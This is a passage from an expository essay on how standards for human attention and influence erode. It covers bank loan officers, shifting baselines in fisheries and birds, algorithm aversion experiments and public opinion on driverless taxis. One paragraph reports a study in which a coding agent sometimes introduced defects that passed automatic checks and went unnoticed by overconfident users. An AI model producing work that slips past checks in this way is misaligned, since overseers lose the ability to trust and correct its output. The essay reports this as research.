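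A change in the Israeli courts is a better test of whether care can recover. In 2012 two of six court districts received extra registrars, for reasons unrelated to the courts' performance, and each civil judge's caseload there fell by an estimated 14%. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, compared small claims in all six districts before and after the change. The judges with fewer cases heard witnesses more often, issued fewer summary judgments and wrote longer opinions. Plaintiffs in their courts became at least 18% more likely to win in full.

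This counts against any general rule that lost care never returns. It contradicts the bank estimates less clearly, because Engel and Weinshall measured what judges did, not what they thought a case deserved. The judges may have kept a high standard for years without the time to meet it. Professional training might explain that, and Oliva expected standards to erode more slowly in professions with strong norms. The extra registrars also stayed, whereas managers at the lending centre would probably have seen the same slack as a reason to employ fewer people.

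Spending less time on a review does not always make it worse. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found that radiologists in the German screening programme spent a median of 16 seconds on scans that the AI had tagged as normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. If nobody had read the "normal" scans, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. In Snyder and colleagues' experiment, participants who had the better algorithm also gave better recommendations than people working without one. Falling review times may therefore reflect a productivity gain, but the lending centre was wrong to assume so without measuring quality.

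Even an alarmingly low level of attention is not, by itself, evidence of erosion. Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna used a software tool to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's, in *Cigna sued following ProPublica report on unreviewed batches of denied claims*. Cigna said the press had "grossly mischaracterized" the tool. If the figure is right, it is hard to call this review. But without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether the doctors' standard had slipped or the process had been like this from the start.

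Reviewers of AI may also relax because its results have been good, a reason that hardly figured at the bank. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom checked less when rushed and some after a run of good results. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Adding staff would not help with that. In a follow-up experiment, 36 people worked with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect that passed the automatic checks, and they often missed it while feeling highly confident. Another interviewee, however, still held the original standard while failing to meet it, because he or she knew the checking was inadequate and called it a problem of discipline.

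An organisation could separate the two by planting cases with known errors among the real ones, recording over several years how many its reviewers catch, and periodically asking the reviewers how much time they think a case deserves. The lending centre had no such test cases, and its standard had to be inferred because nobody had asked its staff how much time they thought a case deserved.

### One office, and only its staff

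No independent team appears to have repeated the estimates at another firm. Oliva and Bean (2008) turned the theory into a training simulator for managers, described in *Developing operational understanding of service quality through a simulation environment*, but had only anecdotal evidence of its benefits. Oliva and Sterman have put the model and the historical data online, so anyone can rerun the simulations to check their calculations. Doing so would not show whether the 19-week estimate, or the lack of upward revision, holds outside one London office in the mid-1990s.

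The standard they estimated also belonged to the employees, who controlled the service directly. A loan officer who thinks an order should take 57 minutes spends 57 minutes on it. If members of the public come to expect less human attention, that affects the service only once it changes what they complain about, vote for or buy.

The customers may not have lowered their expectations. One loan officer reported customers saying, "I'm dehumanized, I just became a number." People who say that are still comparing the centre with something better, probably the branch where somebody knew them. Customer satisfaction with services in the US also fell by five points on a national index between 1994 and 1999. It would have fallen less if customers had lowered their expectations as fast as service declined. The bank's staff took months to get used to a lower standard, but its customers still remembered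 the old one years after the bank began moving the work away.

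## How reference points change between generations and within one life

In time, the bank customers who remember their old branch will move away or die, and people who never had one will replace them. So a reference point can disappear when the people who held it are gone, or when they get used to something lower, as the bank's staff did. Ecologists have studied both processes since 1995, when the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly published a one-page article, *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries*.

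Pauly, himself a fisheries scientist, argued that members of his profession treat the fish stocks they found at the start of their careers as normal and measure later changes against them. The next generation starts work when there are fewer fish and takes the smaller stock as normal. Suppose a stock of 1,000 tonnes halves during each of three thirty-year careers, leaving 125 tonnes. Each scientist has recorded a loss of only one half, although the stock has fallen by seven eighths overall. If the third recommends restoring the stock to its size when she started, she will consider 250 tonnes an ambitious target.

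Nobody in this example has forgotten anything or done careless work. Soga and Gaston (2018) propose in *Shifting baseline syndrome* that the process can also reinforce itself, because lowered standards allow further damage, which lowers standards again. That would make it a form of drift to low performance.

### Never knowing and forgetting

*Evidence for Shifting Baseline Syndrome in Conservation* (Papworth et al., 2009) distinguishes two ways a baseline can shift. In generational amnesia, younger people don't know what things were like before their time. In personal amnesia, people who lived through the change have forgotten the earlier state, or have updated their idea of normal so thoroughly that they think things were always like this.

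They also set conditions for showing that either has happened, which Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) later applied in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*. The environment must have changed, and researchers need records of the change that cover roughly the same places and years as people's memories. To show generational amnesia, they must also find that perceptions of the change differ with age or experience. To show personal amnesia, they must find people who lived through the change but describe past conditions as the same as today's.

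The records matter because a difference between age groups can have more than one explanation. If people of 70 remember twice as many sparrows as people of 30 do, the young may be unaware of a decline or the old may be exaggerating, and only a count of sparrows can show which. Papworth and colleagues had such a count for a village in Yorkshire, where older residents were more aware of how bird numbers had changed over the previous 20 years. But they studied only one village, and 20 years is a short period for testing a theory about generations.

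### Fishers, birdwatchers and lobster boats

The best-known evidence comes from Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish stocks had fallen steeply over 60 years. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) interviewed 108 fishers from three generations. The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest, and four times as many depleted fishing grounds. On their best days, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper as young ones.

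Jones and colleagues object that, without a statistical comparison with biological records, these figures mainly show that the fishers' experience differed with age. A young man who says he has seen two species disappear may be right about what he has seen. It is more telling that few of the young fishers realised that large fish had ever been common, although men who remembered this were still alive.

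In 2018, Jones and colleagues asked 330 people online to rank ten British bird species by how common they were locally, both now and when the participant was 18. They compared the answers with bird census data for each participant's county going back to 1966. Over roughly the same decades, England lost 77% of its cuckoos, while its collared doves quadrupled. Older participants' answers agreed better with the census, even though many of them had to think back much further. Older participants also saw a greater need for action to protect three declining species, which suggests that baselines affect what people want done as well as what they know.

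The ability to recognise birds by sight predicted a good understanding of population trends even better than age did, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020). A keen birdwatcher of 25 may know more about bird populations in 1980 than a neighbour who was alive then but paid no attention to birds. The researchers recruited partly through conservation charities and ornithological groups, so their participants probably knew more about birds than most people do.

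Knowing what used to be normal is different from wanting it back. McClenachan and Neal (2023), in *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, asked 23 lobster fishers in Maine about both. The fishers dated the "natural" Gulf of Maine to a median of 11 years before they started fishing. This result is slightly more hopeful than Pauly's argument implies, since they must have learned about those years from somebody else. But only 9% chose a date before 1900, although people had been fishing the gulf heavily for centuries.

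Cod stocks in the gulf crashed in the early 1990s. Fishers who thought a natural gulf would hold more cod than today had started work in 1982 on average, while those who thought it would hold the same amount had started in 2004. One who began in 2013 said, "I have never seen a codfish." The comparison is fragile because only about four people gave the "same amount" answer. McClenachan and Neal report the difference as significant at the 1% level, but their t of −1.89 with 21 degrees of freedom corresponds to about 7% on an ordinary two-sided test. The correlation between a fisher's starting year and baseline year also depends on excluding one fisher, who answered "1500".

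When the fishers described the future they wanted, most wanted cod to be as plentiful as they remembered. Nine in ten thought there had been fewer lobsters in the past, but none wanted to return to that. They wanted lobster catches to stay at today's level or grow. People seem to use the past as their standard only when it was better for them than the present.

### Cases where age made no difference

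Pauly's original claim, which was about professionals, has not held up well. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England, some of them volunteers. For each of six species, they asked how many birds there were, the most there had been, and how many there should be. Experience had no significant effect on any of the answers. With only 44 people, they could have missed a small effect, but they calculated that it would make little practical difference. Professionals who set targets may have census figures, which would protect them from relying on what they saw early in their careers.

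*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) also found no age difference in perceived change. The researchers asked some 210 residents of two rural communities in north-eastern Brazil, one beside a degraded forest and one beside a protected forest, whether ten medicinal tree species had become more or less available since their childhood or first contact with them. Answers did not differ by age in either community. The researchers suggest that elders pass on what they know. They also mention that people grow these species in small orchards, so the trees may never have become scarce for the people who use them. Without a count of the trees, it is impossible to tell whether residents of different ages agreed because memories of past availability were well preserved or because availability had not changed.

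### Fifty-five measures out of sixty-four

*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024) compiles 73 studies from 30 countries, covering 77 measures of how people of different ages see changes in fish, wildlife, climate, land or pollution. Thirteen measures gave unclear or conflicting results. Of the other 64, older people held the higher baseline in 55 (86%) and younger people in nine. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

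They reached this figure by vote counting, which records only the direction of each result. A study in which old farmers remember slightly more rain counts as much as one from Italy in which the youngest fishers saw over 80% fewer seabed species as depleted than the oldest, and a sample of eleven people counts as much as a sample of a thousand. The figure also depends on how unclear results are treated. If they stay in the total, older people held the higher baseline in 71% of all measures. The share drops to 57% for climate change, which accounts for more than half the measures. The share is highest for depleted natural resources such as fish, at 22 of 23, but Soga and Gaston suspect that fisheries researchers who found no age difference may not have published.

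The studies were of moderate quality, averaging 2.0 out of 5 on a standard scale. Only half checked whether something other than age, such as gender, could explain the difference. About 80% of the measures came from farmers, fishers and others in primary industries, whose work gives them unusually good reason to notice fish and rain. Among everyone else, 12 of 14 classifiable measures were also consistent with the theory, but that is a small number of measures.

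Older people may also remember their youth as better than it was. Soga and Gaston think this had little influence on the results, because nearly all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. Older people therefore didn't invent the decline, but they could still have exaggerated it. *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Jones, 2021) describes the opposite error, consistency bias, in which people remember the past as more like the present than it was. Nobody knows which bias is stronger in the 73 studies.

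Another difficulty is that some of the studies asked how much things had changed, which Soga and Gaston acknowledge is an indirect measure of a baseline. A 70-year-old has 50 years of adult experience to report on and a 25-year-old has five, so in a declining environment they will give different answers even if both have perfect memories and the younger one knows the environment's full history.

None of the studies followed people over time, so change has to be inferred from differences between age groups. Suppose 70-year-olds in every generation want more fish in the sea than 20-year-olds do. Surveys in 1970 and 2020 would then find the same age gap, even though the average standard had not changed. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make. If people of every age forget the past equally fast, a survey will find no age gap, even though the standard may be collapsing. The English bird managers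 and the Brazilian villagers could in principle be examples of this, though nothing in either study suggests that they are.

### How fast each kind of forgetting works

Generational and personal amnesia can have very different effects on how much of a decline people notice. Suppose human influence has long been falling by one point a year, and adults are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 80. If everyone keeps the level from when they were 20 as their reference point, a 20-year-old's reference point is the present level, a 50-year-old's is 30 points higher, and an 80-year-old's is 60 points higher. The average reference point is 30 points above the present level.

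Now suppose that everyone, whatever their age, compares the present with the average of the last ten years. Influence fell steadily by ten points over that period, so the average is only five points above the present, and the same loss looks one sixth as large.

This would matter a good deal in the earlier equations for human influence, where people who gave no weight to a fixed standard lost one point a year. They would lose influence at the same rate if their reference point were a ten-year average and the pressure from automation were unchanged. If they instead kept the level they knew at age 20 as their reference point, the larger gap between that level and their current influence would produce more resistance, and influence would eventually fall by only about 0.3 points a year. As before, this assumes that discontent leads to effective action.

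The difference is even clearer when the change is new and fast. The table shows what happens if influence has always been 100 and then starts to fall by 5 points a year.

| Years since the fall began | Influence | Average reference point if people keep the level they met at 20 | Average reference point if people use the last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 99.0 | 93.8 |
| 10 | 50 | 95.8 | 75.0 |
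| 15 | 25 | 90.6 | 50.0 |

After ten years, generational replacement has lowered the average reference point by only about 4 points, because five sixths of adults turned 20 before the trouble started. Adjustment within people's lives has lowered it by 25 points.

AI looks much more like the case in the table than like a slow decline over sixty years. Someone who turns 18 in December 2026 was about 14 when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so practically every adult can remember life before such chatbots, and generational amnesia has hardly had time to begin. If the public's reference point for human influence over AI decisions is already moving, people must be changing their minds about what is normal. For the next decade or two, such changes may matter more than the arrival of new generations. Older forms of automation are different, because many adults have never known a bank without a telephone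 menu.

### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

The best measurement of how fast people adjust concerns the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They compared how many posts mentioned the weather in each county each week with how far the temperature was from the county's average for that week in the 1980s. Some counties had been having unusual temperatures for years and others had not, so the researchers could see whether people stopped remarking on them.

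People quickly stopped commenting on unusual weather as it became familiar. In the colder part of the sample, a week 3 °C below the old average drew extra comment where such weeks were new, but none where they had occurred for more than five years in a row. The pattern fits a baseline that people form from the weather of two to eight years earlier, with years two to four counting most. If all those years counted equally, the baseline would lag five years behind the present, the same lag as the ten-year average in the calculation above. The extra weight on recent years makes the lag a little shorter. Unusual heat seemed to lose its novelty even faster, though the estimates for hot weather are less precise.

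Moore and colleagues then applied this baseline to climate projections for a high-emissions future. In these projections, the United States gets much hotter over the century, but its residents would find the weather cooler than they expected in about a quarter of years.

Very cold weeks and hot, humid weeks made people's posts more negative, even when the posts did not mention the weather. This effect was still there after five to ten years of exposure, long after the temperature had stopped surprising people and they had stopped talking about it.

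So people can have one reference point for what is surprising and another for what is bad, and only the one for surprise moved in these data. If human influence works the same way, people who no longer remark that they can never reach a human being may still hate it. Whether they act on that would depend on which reference point drives complaints and votes. Moore and colleagues found a hint that surprise has some political effect. Belief in climate change was higher in counties where recent temperatures were unusual by the shifting baseline, even after they allowed for total warming since the 1980s. They call this an initial result, and it is only a correlation.

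The five-year figure may also not apply to the loss of human influence. Moore and colleagues compared counties with different histories and did not follow individuals as they adjusted. They warn that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures. Similarly, a wrongful arrest or a cancelled pension could be harder to get used to than another year of slightly worse customer service. Unlike people facing a change in the weather, people who lose influence over an office or a company also sometimes have someone to blame and complain to.

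### Why human influence is harder to study than fish

Papworth and colleagues' first condition is proof that the thing itself has changed. Researchers can't meet this condition for human influence as a whole, because they can't count influence as they count cod. They may be able to meet it for narrower measures, such as the success rate of appeals. They could ask claimants of different ages how often they think appeals used to succeed, and compare the answers with thirty years of an agency's case files. This would test for amnesia about appeals, but it would provide little evidence about elections or the workplace.

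The cohort calculation also assumed that influence has been falling for sixty years, but many people have gained influence in that time. A Swiss woman who turned 20 in 1965 could not vote in federal elections until 1971. If she judges her present influence by what she had at 20, it will seem high. In a population with many people like her, long memories would make a new loss easier to accept.

Laws can also distort how people perceive change. Jones describes a small study in which people believed that some species were recovering after a new conservation law passed, although there was no biological evidence of recovery. The researchers called this the policy-placebo effect. A new right to human review could have a similar effect if people take its existence as proof that somebody is now listening.

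People may also be glad to lose some influence. Hardly anyone prefers an empty sea, but many people would happily let software choose their pension investments or argue with an insurer. Like the lobster fishers, they know that things used to be different and prefer them as they are. If a survey finds young people content with less human involvement than their grandparents expected, researchers would need to ask further questions to learn whether they have never known the alternative or have considered it and don't want it. Which of these is a mistake is a separate question, and better records of the past would help only the people who don't know the alternative.

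## How experience with algorithms changes acceptance of their decisions

Adults who remember life without AI can change their minds about its decisions in several ways. For example, a woman who refuses to get into a driverless taxi may get used to the cars just because they keep passing her house. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed that the more often people see nonsense words, Chinese characters and photographs of strangers, the more they like them, even though they have learned nothing about them. He called this the mere exposure effect. The woman may also learn from friends or the news that the cars rarely crash. She may see one stuck across a junction and become more hostile than before. Or she may start using them on nights when no other taxi will come, and after a year no longer ask herself whether she approves.

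Someone who learns that self-driving cars rarely crash can accept them without lowering her standard. If she stops wanting a human driver because she has grown used to the cars or depends on them, her standard has probably slipped, since neither gives her a new reason to think the cars are good enough. Most studies record only whether acceptance went up or down, so readers have to infer why.

### Seeing an algorithm make mistakes

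In the best-known experiments, experience made people less willing to rely on an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They predicted the class percentile that real students had reached, and a statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. One group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Another made 15 predictions of their own, a third did both, and a fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

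The model was more accurate than the participants. In the group that saw both sets of predictions, the model's average error was 23 percentiles and the participants' was 27. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people without practice and 2.49 among those who had only watched it. Making their own, larger mistakes did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, and in a task about air travel where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. The term now covers any preference for human judgement over an algorithm that performs at least as well.

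Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants in these experiments who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human, although people often cite the experiments as evidence that humans distrust algorithms from the start. In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. They moved 45% of the way towards the algorithm's advice and 30% of the way towards other people's. Someone whose first guess was 183 pounds would have gone down to 174 on the algorithm's advice and to 177 on other people's. Logg and colleagues also asked other researchers to predict the result of a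 similar experiment, and those researchers expected people to rely more on the human advice.

These findings are compatible if people begin with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see mistakes. The effect of experience would then depend on how many mistakes it reveals. A percentile forecast is nearly always wrong by some amount, so someone who watches 15 forecasts sees about 15 errors. A taxi ride usually ends safely at the right address, so a passenger could take a hundred rides without noticing an error.

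Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. This is useful for getting people to take good advice, but it gives less reason to hope that public demand will protect effective influence. A landlord who sets rents by algorithm might placate tenants by letting them adjust the figure by 1%, which would leave nearly all of the decision with the algorithm. Tenants might not settle for so little, though, since the stakes in a forecasting game with a small bonus are much lower than in setting someone's rent.

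### When people prefer the machine

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, proposes that people's response to AI depends on whether they think it is more capable than a human at the task and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. It covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan's summary. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and the task needed no personal treatment, as in predicting sales. A separate group of coders rated each task on both points, so the result depends on how well the coders guessed what participants believed.

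People should see AI as more capable as it improves, and those who accept more AI for that reason have not lowered any standard. Views about personal treatment are closer to a standard, because they concern what people think they are owed. If claimants used to think a disability assessment required a conversation with somebody and later think a form is enough, their idea of a proper assessment has changed, regardless of what the software can do.

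*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combines 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades of experiments on how consumers respond to AI. On average, they responded slightly worse to AI (Cohen's d = −0.21). If the responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to AI would be less favourable than a random person in the comparison group about 56% of the time, against 50% if there were no difference. The gap was larger in transport and public safety than in business. It was smaller in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

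The gap narrowed most for judgements of competence and performance. This is more consistent with learning than with falling standards, because people whose standards had dropped would mind AI less without necessarily thinking it more competent. But experiments in 2005 and 2025 tested different systems on different people, so the trend doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. Some people also seem hard to persuade. *In Praise of Computation* found that people were about equally divided between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm across a range of decisions. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not move at all.

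Habit could increase acceptance without changing anyone's opinion. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) asked people whether they wanted a human or an algorithm to decide, and found that they tended to stay with whichever was the default. Differences in costs and benefits also affected their choice more than differences in accuracy. If the default has the same effect outside the survey, most people will stick with software when an agency makes it the default. High uptake would then be poor evidence that people had come to want the software.

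### Knowing the technology and knowing the task

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, 2023) used representative samples of American adults from 2018 and 2020 to study support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence. People who knew more about AI and similar technologies were more likely to support all of these except weapons. People who used ride-hailing apps, and so had already handed the driving to somebody else, were more positive about autonomous vehicles. But people were less supportive of AI that would directly affect their own lives, especially if it would automate something they were used to doing themselves.

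People familiar with the technology tend to support its use, while those familiar with the task tend to resist it. Logg and colleagues similarly found that experienced professional forecasters relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people also seemed more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves.

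If doing a task makes people resist its automation, resistance may fade as fewer people do it. A 50-year-old driver has thirty years of experience to compare with a machine's, but a granddaughter who never learns to drive will have none and may accept the machine without anyone persuading her to. This would be a form of generational amnesia about a skill instead of a fish stock. The evidence is indirect because these studies compare different people at about the same time, and none follows a skill as it disappears.

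### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis let researchers study the effect of experience outside the laboratory, because they have reached some American cities years before others. The largest change in opinion was in San Francisco. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports polls in which voter support there for allowing fully driverless vehicles to carry passengers rose from 44% in September 2023 to 67% in July 2025, and strong opposition fell from 35% to 16%.

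These polls don't cleanly compare opinion before and after service began. Waymo, which dominates the business, opened its service to everyone in the city in June 2024, but by the end of March its cars had already driven 3.8 million miles there with no one at the wheel (Waymo, 2024). Voters in 2023 were already judging cars they could see in the street. GrowSF is also a local political group, and it does not explain how the earlier poll was done. Still, a 23-point swing in under two years is too large to be sampling error, and it goes in the opposite direction from algorithm aversion.

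Cities still waiting for driverless taxis provide better baselines. In Denver, where Waymo plans to open by the end of 2026, Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports that in an August survey of 400 likely voters, 58% had never ridden in a driverless taxi and thought they were unlikely to, 32% thought they probably would, and 10% already had. Wilson's *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (2026) reports that people in Toronto were willing to let Waymo test its cars only if a human driver stayed behind the wheel.

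Comparisons between cities also suggest that acceptance is higher where people have more exposure. Kothari's *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* reports a survey of more than 3,000 American consumers in which 52% of people in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34% elsewhere. Passengers alone probably can't account for the difference. Even if every passenger was in favour and other residents had the same views as people elsewhere, 27% of residents would have to be passengers to bring support to 52%. In Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% had used a driverless taxi in the previous year, according to USC Schaeffer's *Rise of the Machines*.

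So residents who have never ridden in the cars must also be more favourable than people elsewhere. They may have got used to the cars or heard good things about them. Or they may have been more favourable from the beginning, since companies choose where to launch and are unlikely to start in towns where people like the cars least. A single survey cannot separate these explanations.

Results from Los Angeles suggest that exposure to driverless taxis may not build much confidence in them. In the USC survey of 1,280 residents, which ran from February to May 2026, only 9% considered driverless taxis safe from accidents. For ride-hailing with a human driver the share was 12%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and for private cars it was 27%. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) shows that national confidence has hardly changed, with an index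 of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026, although more people now understand what full automation means.

People may use self-driving cars more without liking them more. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that during 2026, Americans' impression of Waymo worsened while more of them considered using it. Growing habit or dependence could explain this, but so could the service becoming available to more people.

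### Were the riders already in favour?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who have not. Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 American adults in February and March 2026 for *America meets the self-driving car*. About 7% had ridden in a driverless car, and nearly 72% of these riders said they would be comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of everyone else.

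Selection could in theory explain the whole gap. About a quarter of all adults are comfortable riding alone. If a ride never changed anyone's mind, about 20% of comfortable adults and under 3% of the others would have to have ridden to produce these figures, so comfortable people would need to be about eight times as likely to ride. A difference that large seems possible, since people with graduate degrees are nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education, and anyone frightened of driverless cars can easily avoid them.

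Riders' greater trust in driverless cars is probably due partly to the experience of riding and partly to who chooses to ride. People tend to trust the cars more after a first ride, but those who volunteer for one are unlikely to be the most frightened. JD Power's *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) gives a rough idea of how much confidence could come from seeing the cars without riding in them. In August 2024, 20% of the general population were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 34% of people who had seen robotaxis in their own city but never used one, and 76% of riders. Riding can't explain the 14-point difference between the first two groups, which may come from mere exposure, from what people have heard, or from the kind of people who live in Phoenix and San Francisco.

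### A corrected fear or a lower standard

Exposure can correct a fear only if the fear is mistaken, and the fear that driverless cars will crash largely is. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by Axios, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, based on 220 million driverless miles, found 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries. San Franciscans who came to support the cars because they thought them safe were moving towards the evidence, while opinion in Los Angeles is still much further from it.

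Supporters also cite safety. When GrowSF asked 539 of them to explain their support in their own words, 30% said the cars were safer than human driving and 16% said they were safer than ride-hailing. Only 12% said something like "it's the way of the future", which is closer to resignation or habit. These answers are consistent with learning from experience, although people don't always know why they changed their minds, and safety is a more respectable reason than having got used to something.

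The most direct evidence about standards comes from Batur and Pendyala's survey, which covered control as well as trust. Riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable. Yet they were just as likely to want to be able to take over manually if something went wrong and to think that communities should have a say in how transport uses AI. About three quarters of Americans hold each of these views. The results don't fit the idea that riding lowers people's standard for human control, because riders would then want less of it than non-riders.

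People also accept self-driving vehicles while still wanting humans to govern them. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies. In *From Trial to Deployment* (2025), a survey about driverless taxis already in operation, about two thirds of travellers thought the taxis were safe, and more than three quarters wanted regulations to ensure their safety.

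However, people give up nothing by saying in a survey that they want more control, so what they put up with may be a better guide to their standard. Robotaxi passengers normally cannot take the wheel. If 72% of riders are comfortable riding alone and 75% say they want to be able to take over, at least 47% must say they want a form of control that they are comfortable riding without. Their wish may be sincere but no longer affect what they do.

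Some people may prefer to have no driver. In the USC survey, 21% of women rated driverless taxis safe from harassment or crime, compared with 13% for ride-hailing with a driver. A woman who takes a driverless taxi home for this reason is choosing it for the advantage of being alone, not because she has corrected a fear about the technology or lowered her standards. Humans can also still influence the service as a whole without a driver in the car. Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars* mentions that California's regulators have barred Waymo from carrying unaccompanied minors, despite growing demand.

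The taxi evidence supports correction more than erosion, at least for fears about crashes, but it is less informative about other objections. In HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars. Here's Why*, the transport researcher Behram Wali explains that many Americans also judge driverless cars by who benefits and who is harmed, for example by losing their jobs. A good safety record does not answer that objection. If people who held it stop mentioning it once the cars are everywhere, they are more likely to have got used to the cars than to have learned something that answered it.

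### People who did not choose the algorithm

A passenger in a driverless taxi chooses the service, sees how it performs, and can go back to a human driver next time. Someone whose benefit claim, job application or bail hearing depends on an algorithm usually can't do any of these things. The closest equivalent on the road is a pedestrian, who can see whether a driverless car stops for her but has no choice about sharing the street with it. Only 22% of Batur and Pendyala's respondents were comfortable walking or cycling near a driverless car.

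A rejected job applicant can't tell whether the software was right, because nobody finds out how she would have done in the job. Repeated experience of such decisions teaches people little about their accuracy, which removes both the main reason for growing trust and the main reason for algorithm aversion. Familiarity and dependence can still make people more accepting, and these are the influences most likely to lower their standards. Outcomes may also matter more than accuracy, since an applicant who gets the job has a reason to like the software even if it chose her by mistake.

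The taxi results therefore can't be applied to courts or welfare offices. The meta-analysis of aversion and appreciation gives some reason to expect more resistance there, since people tend to think their own case needs personal attention. In one experiment that Logg and colleagues describe, people who imagined themselves as patients were more likely to follow a doctor's recommendation for an operation than a computer's. The experiment did not test how people respond after living for years under a system that decides who gets an operation.

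### What would tell the two apart

To tell whether people have corrected a mistaken fear or lowered their standard, researchers need to follow the same people and ask them about performance and control separately. They could start in Denver by asking residents now, and every year after the driverless service opens, how often they think the cars crash, how safe the cars would have to be before they would accept them, and whether they would want a human driver even if both were equally safe. If the estimates of crashes fell and the other answers stayed the same, people would have corrected a mistake. If fewer people wanted a human driver at equal safety, either their standard for human control would have fallen or they would have found some other advantage in having no driver, which the researchers could ask about.

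Current polls rarely distinguish people who value having a human in control for its own sake from people who fear the machine is unsafe. In August 2025, YouGov found that 78% of Americans would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal, while 9% would choose a driverless one. The question did not hold safety equal, so the 78% may include both groups. *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, calls for studies that track attitudes as exposure increases.

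Randomised experiments could address selection bias. *When Innovation Meets Resistance*, a registered trial led from Wuhan University, gives people information about either the efficiency of driverless taxis or the jobs they might replace, then tracks how much people use the taxis in the short and long term. This can show whether information changes behaviour. To learn about standards, the researchers would also have to ask how much human control people want and, ideally, give a random group free rides.

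Failures also test why people accept the cars. People who accepted them because they thought them reliable should want more human control when the cars prove unreliable, while people whose standard has slipped may not. San Francisco had such a failure on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about 30% of the city. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve them by hand in at least 63 cases.

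A San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters in 2026 found that 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% reacted negatively and 39% had mixed feelings. This can't be compared directly with the 67% support that GrowSF found five months before the blackout, because GrowSF offered no "mixed" answer. Support would have stayed at 67% if 25 of the 39 percentage points with mixed feelings had gone in favour, so a slightly different split would have meant a rise or a fall. Asking GrowSF's voters the same question again in January 2026 would have shown whether those who had come to trust the cars for their reliability still held them to that standard.

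## How what is common comes to be judged normal and right

A man who has never dealt with an automated benefits office can read that most offices now work this way and conclude that they should, without knowing how often the system fails or having grown used to it through mere exposure. Psychologists call a belief about what most people do a descriptive norm, and a belief about what most people approve of an injunctive norm. The two can differ, as when most drivers speed on a road where nearly everyone disapproves of speeding. But experiments show that people readily infer approval from how common a behaviour is, more for some kinds of behaviour than for others.

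### A mixture of the average and the ideal

In *Normality*, Bear and Knobe asked 92 people online about 20 everyday quantities, such as hours of television watched per day. One group estimated the average, another gave the ideal, and a third said what was normal. For television, the mean answers were 4.0 hours for the average, 2.3 for the ideal and 3.0 for normal. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. In a regression predicting the normal amount across all 20, the average had about twice the weight of the ideal (0.70 against 0.33).

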